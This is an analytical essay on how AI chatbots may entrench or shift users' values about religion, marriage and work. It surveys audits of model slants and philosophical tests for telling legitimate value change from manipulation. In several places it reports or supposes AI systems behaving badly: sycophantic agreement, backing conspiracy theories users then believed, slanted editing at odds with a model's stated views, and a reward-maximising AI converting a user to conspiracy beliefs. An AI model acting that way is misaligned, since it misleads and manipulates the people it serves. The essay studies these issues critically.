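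Using copies of one model for everyone probably also made convergence easier. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports that in experiments where participants revised stories in networks, AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that mixed people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. It also mentions early evidence that opinions in mixed groups end up less polarised.

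### Traces in real conversations

The third part of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Their measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree, and ranges from 0 if all the concepts are identical to 1 if they are all unrelated.

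They first checked whether diversity fell over time. Among value-laden concepts, it fell for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5. They suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

They then looked for sudden bends in the trend on the days the website switched to a new version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually and should not cause a bend on a particular day. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study, though other measures gave less consistent results for one switch. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for who they were, their language and the passage of time. All six versions of this analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically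 significant, and the version using the main measure was not.

This is suggestive evidence at best. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and people may narrow their questions to whatever it does well. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also covers what people write about, which is not the same as what they believe. Two users who take opposite sides on abortion may mention much the same concepts, and someone who stops asking about religion may be as devout as before.

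A company with its own chatbot could run a better test by giving randomly chosen users a version trained without recent user feedback. If other users' stated beliefs became more alike over the following year than this group's did, that would be strong evidence of the loop. Outside researchers could test part of the mechanism with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers, as Qiu and colleagues propose.

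### Retraining, rivals and disagreement

Frequent retraining helps when a model is out of date but makes things worse when a model exaggerates the majority. In the mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that keeps up with its user delays change less. But retraining also closes the feedback loop. In the illustrative calculation, a model frozen at its first answer of 77% could never push the majority above 77%, whereas one that developers retrain every round pushes it towards 100%.

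When an assistant and its user agree, a mistake they share may go unnoticed. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree, even though neither has kept up with changing circumstances. In that case, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

Competition between companies could weaken a loop that holds existing values in place if their models gave different advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models in *Advising or Convincing?*. On public policy, three of the models mostly took up whatever position the user leaned towards, Grok 4.6 moved towards pressing its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Someone using all six would therefore not hear a single majority view. All six could argue either side well when asked,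 so the differences come from how the companies trained them.

Other evidence suggests the models are more alike than this. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft and polish social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, largely in the same directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. The models' own statements about atheism were favourable, so asking a model for its opinion would not have revealed which way it edited. If most people use such tools, a choice of several companies offers less protection against a shared shift in opinion than it seems to.

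These shared slants are a different problem from entrenchment. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' theory, AI acts like an extra neighbour who has the same opinion in every conversation and draws everyone towards it. The majority view spreads if it matches the AI's and declines if it doesn't. In the last column of the illustrative table, the two differ, and the majority disappears within five rounds.

Models often differ from their users on values. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other societies. A chatbot that tried to reflect prevailing values in a non-Western country might therefore get them wrong, and repeated use would pull people towards its mistaken picture. This would worry a preservationist far more than a supporter of openness, though the supporter of openness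 would have little reason to welcome a change nobody had argued for.

The effect also depends on how similar the people in a group are. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which a neutral model changed opinions considerably more in groups of similar people than in mixed ones, arguably because similar people would otherwise have reinforced each other's views. A balanced chatbot might therefore loosen values most in a close religious community, where the young woman's relatives and friends largely agree about whom she should marry.

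A chatbot that instead follows its user would support the dissenter as readily as the conformist. It would not add to the majority, but it would make both surer of what they already thought. Three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested behaved roughly like this on public policy. If they treat family questions the same way, the young woman would hear good reasons for whichever choice she was leaning towards when she wrote.

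## How chatbots now answer on religion, family and work

OpenAI's written rules prohibit its models from steering users on contested moral questions, but audits show that models from several companies often do. In a typical audit, researchers send a model many prompts that differ in one detail, such as the name of a religion or a country, and have another model score the replies. The evidence is fairly good on religion, mixed on marriage and work, and thin on most other family questions.

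### Who asks for advice

Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a poll of 2,000 British adults, published in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank. In the poll, 21% of adults, and 42% of Generation Z, said they ask chatbots for personal guidance. Of those who asked, 54% found AI more helpful than their friends and family, and 30% found the two equally helpful. People who got poor advice have probably stopped asking, so these figures may overstate how helpful chatbots are. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* found in July 2025 that 18% of 2,189 British adults online had ever used AI for advice on personal problems. The two polls used different questions, so they don't show how fast the habit is growing.

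Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Careers made up 26% of these requests and relationships 12%, while parenting and spirituality were less common. About 22% of the people mentioned other support, such as family, friends or professionals. The transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's decision.

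### Joining and leaving a faith

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models treat conversions evenly. In each prompt, the user said they had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn towards another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The prompts covered conversions in both directions between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 182 ordered pairs.

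GPT-5.4 scored every reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also scored 28 of the replies, and in 88% of comparisons the model came within a point of their consensus. For each group, the researchers calculated

preference = *J* − *L*

Here *J* is the average score when users want to join the group and *L* is the average when they want to leave it. A model can score zero for every group by urging everyone to think again or by congratulating everyone, and Israelsen and colleagues regard both as coherent positions. The test detects a model that congratulates people on joining one faith and warns them against joining another.

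Every reply counts once towards joining and once towards leaving, so a model's preference scores must add up to zero across the 14 groups. If some groups score above zero, others must score below it, even if the model is friendly to all of them.

All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. Rewording the question, for example to say that the user had already decided, did not change the overall pattern. Few replies told users outright what to do, and the slant usually came from what the replies emphasised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked a Catholic drawn to Buddhism whether they had explored Catholic contemplative traditions as thoroughly as Buddhism. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a Hindu's move to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution".

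The averages hide large differences between models. Buddhism looks evenly treated on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of any kind, while the rest tended to encourage them. Someone wavering in their faith could therefore get quite different advice depending on which app they use.

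Agnosticism's ranking depends on the measure. Models supported both becoming agnostic and ceasing to be agnostic, but supported the second more. A count of endorsements could therefore put agnosticism near the top, while subtracting support for leaving it from support for adopting it puts it near the bottom. This may explain why Christianity Daily's *Study finds AI models most favor agnosticism* seems to contradict the finding that models disfavour it. The article describes tests of 14 models, which are part of the same project. Brigham Young University (BYU), which leads the research consortium, gave that number when it announced the work in May 2026.

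An uneven score could reflect real differences between religions rather than prejudice. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about pressure to conform and the shunning of people who leave, and these facts are relevant to anyone thinking of joining. Some religions also do not seek converts, which could affect how a model answers. A further test could check for prejudice by describing each group's practices without naming it. The model would be responding to the practices if its warnings stayed the same, and to the name if they disappeared.

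The audit also used single messages with no personal history, and its scoring instructions told GPT-5.4 that it was looking for bias. BYU belongs to the Latter-day Saint church, one of the 14 groups, so it would be useful for researchers without such a tie to repeat the audit.

### When religion goes unmentioned

A chatbot can also steer users by what it leaves out. If it suggests a therapist, a friend and meditation to a grieving user, but not a priest or prayer, it favours a secular way of coping.

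Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, put 150 everyday questions to 27 models. None of the questions was explicitly about religion; they covered topics such as whether friends may lie to each other and how to save a marriage after infidelity. An answer passed if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion.

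Models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) compares the results by theme. On grief and loss, people expected religion to come up 59% of the time, and models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% on family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% on personal ethics.

These gaps overstate how far models generally depart from people's expectations, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. They had also sought out many of the questions because religion would be an important part of a good answer. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", not what they want from a chatbot. Across the full set, the average rating was close to "maybe".

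Some of the scoring is doubtful too. "How old is the universe?" counts as a question with a religious gap, so a model that answers only "13.8 billion years" gets no credit. GPT-5.4 told someone troubled by past mistakes that seeing a "spiritual advisor" might help, yet the researchers present this reply as containing no religion.

Wingate and colleagues also conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions, such as the meaning of life, than for practical troubles such as grief. This conclusion is doubtful, because grief is among the higher-scoring themes in their own breakdown of the 150 questions. Their basic finding, that nearly all the models seldom mention religion even on questions about forgiveness and marriage, is more credible because the threshold for counting a mention was very low.

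Chatbots can also be sycophantic when users bring up faith themselves. Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophantic replies from Claude in 9% of conversations seeking guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also more likely to give way when users pushed back. Newer models did better in Anthropic's tests, with Claude Opus 4.7 about half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. A chatbot that rarely mentions religion but readily agrees with users who do will tend to leave the views of both secular and devout users unchanged.

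### Marriage and family

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) audited the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to ten dilemmas. In one, which closely resembles the young woman's, the user's family has found a suitable match and begun making plans, but the user feels no emotional connection. The models answered each dilemma for users from ten countries, in English and in local languages. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced.

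Jeripity Venkata reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, as measured by the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about their beliefs. That comparison is unreliable because the audit uses survey question 75 to measure opinion on women's careers and question 71 to measure opinion on authority. According to the list of questions in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 71 is about confidence in the government. The audit's largest gap, on whether a wife should keep her job, therefore compares the advice with people's trust in universities.

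The scores for the advice itself do not depend on the survey. Adding the survey figures back to the gaps that Jeripity Venkata reports gives these averages across all ten countries:

| Dilemma | Average score |
|---|---|
| A husband and both families want a wife to give up her career | 4.3 |
| A family presses for a match the user does not love | 4.2 |
| An unhappy couple with young children consider divorce | 3.9 |
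| A religious gathering clashes with a career opportunity | 3.2 |
| An employee thinks the manager's decision is wrong | 3.1 |

On marriage, the models clearly leaned towards the individual's own choice. On the religious gathering and the manager, they were close to balanced. Their advice also varied with the user's country, with scores across all ten dilemmas averaging about 3 for Indian users and more than 4 for German users. But each dilemma had only one version, and agreement between the two scoring models was only moderate.

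Models look much more cautious when compared with Reddit users. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four small or inexpensive models with the most popular replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. It rated how far the wording favoured leaving a partner on a scale from 0 to 1. The Reddit replies scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts, many about abuse or infidelity, where at least 70% of commenters used the language of leaving, the top replies scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57.

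One of these posts described a partner who tracked the user's location and restricted her friendships. The top commenter called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model's reply was to ask whether she had tried talking openly about her feelings. Someone worried about the decline of marriage might welcome the models' general tendency not to advise leaving, but not in a case like this, where suggesting more talk could leave a person in danger. Van Nuenen stresses that the forum is not a standard for good advice, since its voting system rewards blunt verdicts.

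Similar chatbots can therefore seem to undermine marriage in one comparison and protect it in another. The difference may also come from the questions, since it is consistent to prefer both that people choose their own spouse and that couples try to repair a relationship.

The little evidence available suggests that models' responses favor adult children in disagreements with their parents. In one exchange in *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy, a user complained that a partner's parents kept pressing for a proposal. A human adviser replied that the user was lucky the parents accepted the relationship at all. One model's response was that "your happiness and family structure are valid, regardless of their cultural expectations". This is a single example, and models and their training have changed since.

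Evidence on other family matters is even thinner. Jeripity Venkata's audit includes one dilemma about an eldest child with ageing parents and a job offer abroad. No large audit appears to compare models' advice on having children, caring for parents or cutting off a relative with what people in the user's country believe. Suitable questions already exist, such as one in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) from a user whose partner is pressing them to have a child.

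### Work, leisure and the World Values Survey

The clearest finding on work is that models favour personal growth. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, 1,760 of them about careers. GPT-4o named the value behind each of the two options in a dilemma, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. The researchers grouped these values into growth, security, achievement and connection to others. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to choose one option in each dilemma.

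For each pair of families of values, Chen and colleagues counted how often a model chose one over the other when a dilemma set them against each other. All three models consistently put growth ahead of connection in questions about both careers and friendship. Swapping the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the models were not simply picking whichever option appeared first. However, a real chatbot does not have to pick one option without comment, and a reply that discussed both might favour growth less strongly. The study also does not establish that the models favour growth more than people giving advice would.

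There is hardly any evidence on leisure. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) gave GPT-4o questions from the World Values Survey. The model rated family, friends and work as very important, leisure as rather important and religion as not very important. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a survey answer is a poor guide to what a chatbot would tell someone considering shorter hours.

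*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison with the World Values Survey, covering general values such as tradition, security and self-direction. The researchers questioned 106 models 150,000 times each and placed their answers on the same ten scales as those of about 95,000 people. The models clustered together outside the range of any country. Most differed more from their closest country than the two most different countries did from each other. The leading commercial models came closest to a group, about a tenth of the people surveyed, who put unusual weight on excitement, power and choosing for themselves.

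As expected, one model's answers vary less than a whole nation's. It matters more that the values the models express do not match the prevailing values of any country. However, general scales cannot show what a model would say about a particular marriage or job.

### Three standards of even-handedness

These audits disagree partly because they use different standards. Israelsen and colleagues ask whether a model treats all faiths alike. Wingate and colleagues, and the comparisons with the World Values Survey, ask whether it matches what most people in a society expect or believe. A devout user might ask instead whether it answers faithfully from within their own tradition. A model can meet one of these standards while failing the others:

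| What the chatbot does | Symmetry between faiths | The user's own tradition | The local majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves religion out for everyone | Meets it | Fails devout users | Fails where most people expect religion |
| Answers each user from within their own faith | Can fail, because faiths differ | Meets it | Fails where the user's faith is a minority |
| Gives the answer most local people would give | Fails, because it favours the majority faith | Fails minorities and dissenters | Meets it |

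A tester can check for symmetry without knowing which faith is true or what the user believes. But the check doesn't measure quality, since a model that gave everyone the same useless answer would pass. Symmetry can also conflict with describing the traditions accurately. Suppose a chatbot always explains what the user's present faith teaches about leaving. It follows one rule for everybody, but its replies would discourage some users far more than others, because some faiths treat leaving as a grave wrong and others accept it easily. The paired test would record this as an uneven preference.

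Answering from within a user's tradition also requires someone to decide what the tradition teaches. A devout family and their daughter, for example, may disagree about what their shared tradition requires of her. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, a chatbot for Shia Muslims. Its founder thought that general chatbots lacked the religious context to answer Shia users' questions accurately. Hyder.ai aims to separate established sources from points on which scholars legitimately differ. Brown also interviewed Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion, who asks whether a group that trains such a model also shapes how its users understand their faith.

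The local majority view is easier to measure but harder to justify as a standard for advice. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests chatbots for child safety, applies different rules for different countries. For China, it marks a reply down if it coaches a child to defy or directly confront their parents, because respect for parents is central to family life there. It favors replies that help the child find a face-saving way to tell someone. This may well protect a child who would suffer for openly challenging their parents, but the same rule could amount to telling an adult to obey hers.

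Being considerate by local standards does not necessarily mean giving the answer the local majority would give. *APRiL* (2026), a test of awareness of Chinese social life, includes a scenario in which parents want their daughter to marry a well-off man from her home town. In a reply written by a person, the daughter thanks her parents for their sacrifices but refuses because she wants a career in a big city. The assessors gave the reply 75, criticising it for dwelling on guilt and lacking a plan to continue the discussion, but not for refusing.

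A chatbot can also nominally meet all three standards and still not help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether advice answers the question the user asked. In one example, a user with two children fights with their partner every day and wants to know whether to try therapy or separate. "Only you can decide" counts as a failure because the user asked for a way to compare the two options. OpenAI's model reply to a user thinking of leaving a boyfriend uses almost the same wording. A useful reply to the young woman would have to compare the marriage and the job by some criteria, and choosing those criteria again raises the question of whose standard to use.

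## How to tell acceptable value change from manipulation

A chatbot's advice about a marriage or a career can change what someone values, whichever standard the chatbot follows. People change each other's values all the time and object to only some of the ways this happens. The three views disagree about which influence is acceptable, so each needs a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation.

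### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Researcher Nora Ammann treats this as a problem for AI design in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and in the essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*. Ammann argues that because human values are malleable and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change, these systems can wrong people either by causing illegitimate change or by preventing legitimate change.

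Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good, because someone whose values have changed also has a new standard for judging the change. In Ammann's example, a man suspects he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and gradually comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because a cult that venerates it used drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so any objection must be to the process. Ammann tentatively attributes the difference to self-determination. The man could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any point, while the cult weakened the woman's ability to do so.

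A third person watches the jazz videos that an app keeps recommending and becomes obsessed. Nobody coerced them, but they never set out to explore jazz, and the app may exploit habits that make it hard to stop. Ammann considers this change only partly legitimate. The same is probably true of much of a chatbot's influence.

Ammann discusses blocked change using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. Once people express a value as an explicit measure, such as a school grade, they tend to notice what it covers and overlook the rest, such as curiosity. An assistant that picks hobbies to match a fixed record of a user's tastes could similarly keep the user from discovering new ones. Failing to suggest a new hobby is hardly a wrong, but it is more serious for a chatbot to refuse to discuss leaving a religion, because it withholds help from someone who has already begun to reconsider.

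A cult can manipulate people's beliefs as well as their values. We would therefore still need to tell acceptable change from manipulation even if, as a sceptic might say, people's deepest values never change, only their beliefs about how to serve them. On that view, the jazz lover valued beauty all along.

### Consent and transformative experience

One test is whether the person agreed to the influence beforehand. This is easy to apply when a user asks a chatbot to argue against their opinion, but harder when the user later withdraws their agreement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her first instruction permits the assistant to refuse the second, but the second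 withdraws that permission, so consent alone does not settle which one the assistant should follow.

Some changes are also impossible to understand in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child, and her best-known imaginary one is becoming a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but becoming vampires changed their tastes. Someone can agree to either change but cannot know beforehand what life will be like for the person they become.

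Paul concludes that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how good it would be. They can still choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally work towards values they do not yet fully have, like the man who suspected he was missing something in jazz.

Religious conversion shows that the consent test can also be too strict. According to the New Testament, Saul of Tarsus was persecuting Christians when a vision converted him. He would surely have refused the change beforehand, yet he preached his new faith for the rest of his life. Many later converts say that they did not seek their faith but are grateful for it.

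Consent works better as a rule for chatbots than as a general test of acceptable value change. A developer can require a model to get the user's permission before trying to persuade them, even though that permission can't cover every effect the persuasion might have.

### Endorsement afterwards

The philosopher L.A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed judging a nudge (a change in how options are presented that makes one choice more likely) by whether the person later thinks they are better off. Saul's conversion to Christianity passes this test, but any manipulation also passes if the victim is later grateful for it.

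Usage data suggest this is a practical problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had supported, and most still believed them. Some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. In another group of about 50, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me."

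These users noticed when a message went badly, but not when their own beliefs had become false. In separate feedback data, people gave a thumbs up unusually often to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues note that this could reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. The researchers could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, so they will have missed some.

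Oppression makes acceptable value change harder to tell from manipulation, because people may stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster examined these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. A woman whose family never let her study may stop wanting to, and may sincerely say she is content. Her endorsement is poor evidence that the restriction was good for her, because it may reflect only what she could realistically hope for.

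An outsider who dismisses a woman's contentment with a traditional life can be wrong. She may prefer family life to a career after thinking about it harder than her critics have. It would help to know whether she would keep that preference if she had a real chance to study, but few people get to find out. A chatbot can at least describe the options accurately without assuming that she wants a traditional life only because she couldn't have another.

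### Awareness of the influence

Manipulators often hide what they are doing, so another test is whether the person knew about the influence. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour marriage fails this test.

But knowing about an influence doesn't always protect people from it. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, warning people about the bias did not reduce how much their opinions changed. Many gamblers continue to play even though they know that casinos design their machines to keep them playing.

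Unnoticed influence is not always manipulative. Children absorb their parents' manners and religion long before they can notice it happening. If that counted as manipulation, so would nearly every upbringing. It matters more whether someone hides an influence from a person who would want to know about it, and parents who take a child to worship do so openly.

An unintended slant is harder to classify because the developer may not know about it either. For example, nobody was hiding the models' slant toward some religious conversions over others before researchers measured it. But a developer who keeps quiet after an audit reveals such a slant is concealing it from users.

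### Reasons that survive scrutiny

A new value might also be acceptable if the person would keep it after learning how they acquired it and hearing the best objections to it. The woman from the cult might pass this test, since she could leave, learn how the cult's methods worked and still love jazz. Her taste would then be her own, but the cult would still have wronged her. The test is therefore better at showing which values a person has reason to keep than whether someone treated that person properly.

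Religious conversion raises the problem of whose standards to use. A convert may count scripture, prayer and a sense of God's presence as reasons, while a sceptic may accept none of them. Both can examine the conversion carefully and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was acceptable.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose the narrower requirement that an AI system not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. The requirement does not cover moral disagreement. It would prohibit a chatbot from inventing statistics about how unhappy people are after leaving a faith, but it could not be used to settle whether God exists, because people do not agree on what would count as evidence.

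A selection of true statements can also mislead. If a chatbot tells the young woman only about arranged marriages that failed, she will probably overestimate how often they fail, even if every story is true. Developers who adopt this rule should therefore measure what users believe after a conversation, as well as checking whether each statement is true.

Scrutiny can also come too early. At first, the man who was curious about jazz had no argument that would have convinced a critic. If he had needed one before he started listening, he would never have learned what was good about jazz.

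### Freedom to turn back

Ammann's main test is whether people can stop or redirect a change while it is under way. This test is practical because a developer can apply it without deciding which values are good. For example, the developer can check whether users can switch off an assistant's memory, or whether the assistant discourages them from seeking advice elsewhere.

Some worthwhile changes are irreversible, though. Parents cannot go back to being people who never had a child, and marriage vows and a monk's final vows are partly meant to be binding. For such commitments, freedom matters most beforehand, during an engagement or a period as a novice.

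Freedom to leave may also be weak evidence that someone wasn't manipulated. A cult member may be free to leave but no longer want to, because the cult has taught her to fear everyone outside. For similar reasons, someone who has adapted to oppression may not seek a way out. Testing whether people can leave therefore works best early in the change, before the influence has weakened their wish to leave.

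People have less reason to bind themselves to a chatbot than to a spouse or a religious order. A user may want to make a lasting commitment after talking to a chatbot, but rarely needs to be prevented from leaving the chatbot. Alice is a partial exception, since she asked for an assistant that would hold her to her diet.

### When the person keeping score can change

An engineer who trains an AI system needs to specify what it should try to achieve, and this turns the choice between a person's earlier and later values into a mathematical problem. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, in which an agent collects a score for each step it takes. The scoring rule, or reward function, represents what the person wants and never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward version, which has five parts:

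- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include whatever affects their judgement, such as values, beliefs and moods;
- *A*, the actions open to the AI;
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from *θ* to *θ*′;
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*), the score that the person in cognitive state *θ* gives to that step.

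The AI's actions can change the person's values, *θ*, and therefore how its behavior is scored. If one way of behaving scores best under every set of values the person could come to hold, the AI should behave that way. Otherwise someone has to decide which of those values to score by, because the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

Suppose an assistant could lead the young woman to care much more about her career and less about her family's wishes. A full comparison of her life with and without this influence needs to score each life by both her present values and her new ones. Suppose that without the influence, her life would score 6 by her present values and 4 by the new ones. With it, her life would score 3 by her present values and 9 by the new ones.

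| | By her present values | By the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6 | 4 |
| Influenced | 3 | 9 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Five of them give these results, if the scores are totals for the life that follows and her values would otherwise have stayed the same:

| Objective | Whose values count | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she has now | Forbids it (3 is less than 6) | Can hold her to values she would have outgrown |
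| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Recommends it (9 beats 6) | Rewards changing people so that they approve |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Recommends it (9 beats 6) | Adds up scores from different selves |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Forbids it (3 is less than 6) | Gives up on AI helping people to better values |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those she could come to have | Forbids it (3 is less than 6) | Often allows only inaction |

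Of the other three, one bars the AI from changing how her values would have developed without it, one looks only one step ahead, and one has designers choose which values count.

Some current training methods resemble these objectives. A system that recommends videos to maximise clicks over time uses something like real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. People who rate chatbot answers usually do so after reading them, which is closer to final reward and can reward a model for flattering them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the general point that if a system has influenced what people want, satisfying those wants "shapes people rather than serving them".

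In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before conversion, Bob assigns 10 per round to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. After conversion, he assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing them. Over two rounds, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three rounds, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores only 30. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

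Judging by the initial values avoids this if Bob starts out unconverted. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist and later comes to his senses, the same objective would lead the AI to convert him back. It can also push people to change. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, whatever he came to feel about it.

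A compromise would be to weigh the selves against each other, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes for people's own decisions. By the young woman's present values the influence costs 3 points, and by her new values it gains 5. If her present values have weight *w* and her new ones 1 − *w*, the influence is worthwhile when

5(1 − *w*) > 3*w*

This holds for any *w* below 0.625. But a point may not mean the same to both selves. If the new self's points counted double, the limit would rise to about 0.77, so at *w* = 0.7 the verdict would depend on how the two selves' scales are compared, which no measurement can settle.

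### Changes the strictest rule forbids

Unambiguous desirability is the most protective rule that still allows some influence. It requires the AI's behaviour to score at least as well as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to have. The young woman's assistant could influence her if the new life scored 7 instead of 3 under her present values. Teaching her a language would also be allowed if she would be glad to know it under either set of values.

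The rule treats very different changes alike. Carroll and colleagues give Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, exactly the same scores as Bob. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more. The rule forbids nudging her, just as it forbids converting Bob. Many people would want Bob left alone and Diana nudged, although she may have a good reason to rest. No rule that uses only the scores can separate the two cases, because the scores don't record that Bob comes to believe falsehoods while Diana gets some exercise.

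Moral change often looks like a loss to the person who has not yet changed. Suppose an argument persuades a slaveholder to free the people he enslaves. By his old values he has thrown away his wealth and standing, so the rule would forbid an AI to make the argument. The freedom of the enslaved people would not count in the argument's favour, because the rule depends only on the values of the person the AI is influencing.

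A defender could reply that the slaveholder may also want to know if he is wrong, and that if he values this enough, his present values could favour a life in which he finds out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes about one's own wishes only indirectly, through the scores. Including them would make the rule less restrictive and let it vary between people. Someone who wants to test their faith could invite hard questions, while someone who has resolved to keep it could decline them. But the rule would still protect the values of a slaveholder who did not want to know whether he was wrong.

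The rule always permits doing nothing, so it favours whatever would have happened anyway. Kanwal and Tran consider this too cautious, particularly where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They propose that an AI system should serve people's well-being within several limits. It should avoid setting their immediate wants against their deeper values, leave them able to endorse the result, restrict how far and how fast it changes their preferences, avoid adding to factual error, and preserve their options when it is unsure what they want.

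The limits can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a manipulated person's approval would not be enough if the AI had changed their preferences too much or misled them about the facts. But Kanwal and Tran leave the thresholds open, and their cap on influence could penalise good teaching for achieving the lasting change it aims at. The cap applies to the distance between the person's preferences and what they would otherwise have been, added up over time, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses as much of the allowance as a shift of 1 that lasts 10. Comparing an AI tutor with a human one, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for education, would avoid some of this problem.

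### When a whole society changes

A society cannot consent to a change in its values the way one person can. A vote can authorise a law, but the outvoted have not agreed and young children have no say. Companies usually retrain their chatbots without any vote. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% would not necessarily agree to such influence.

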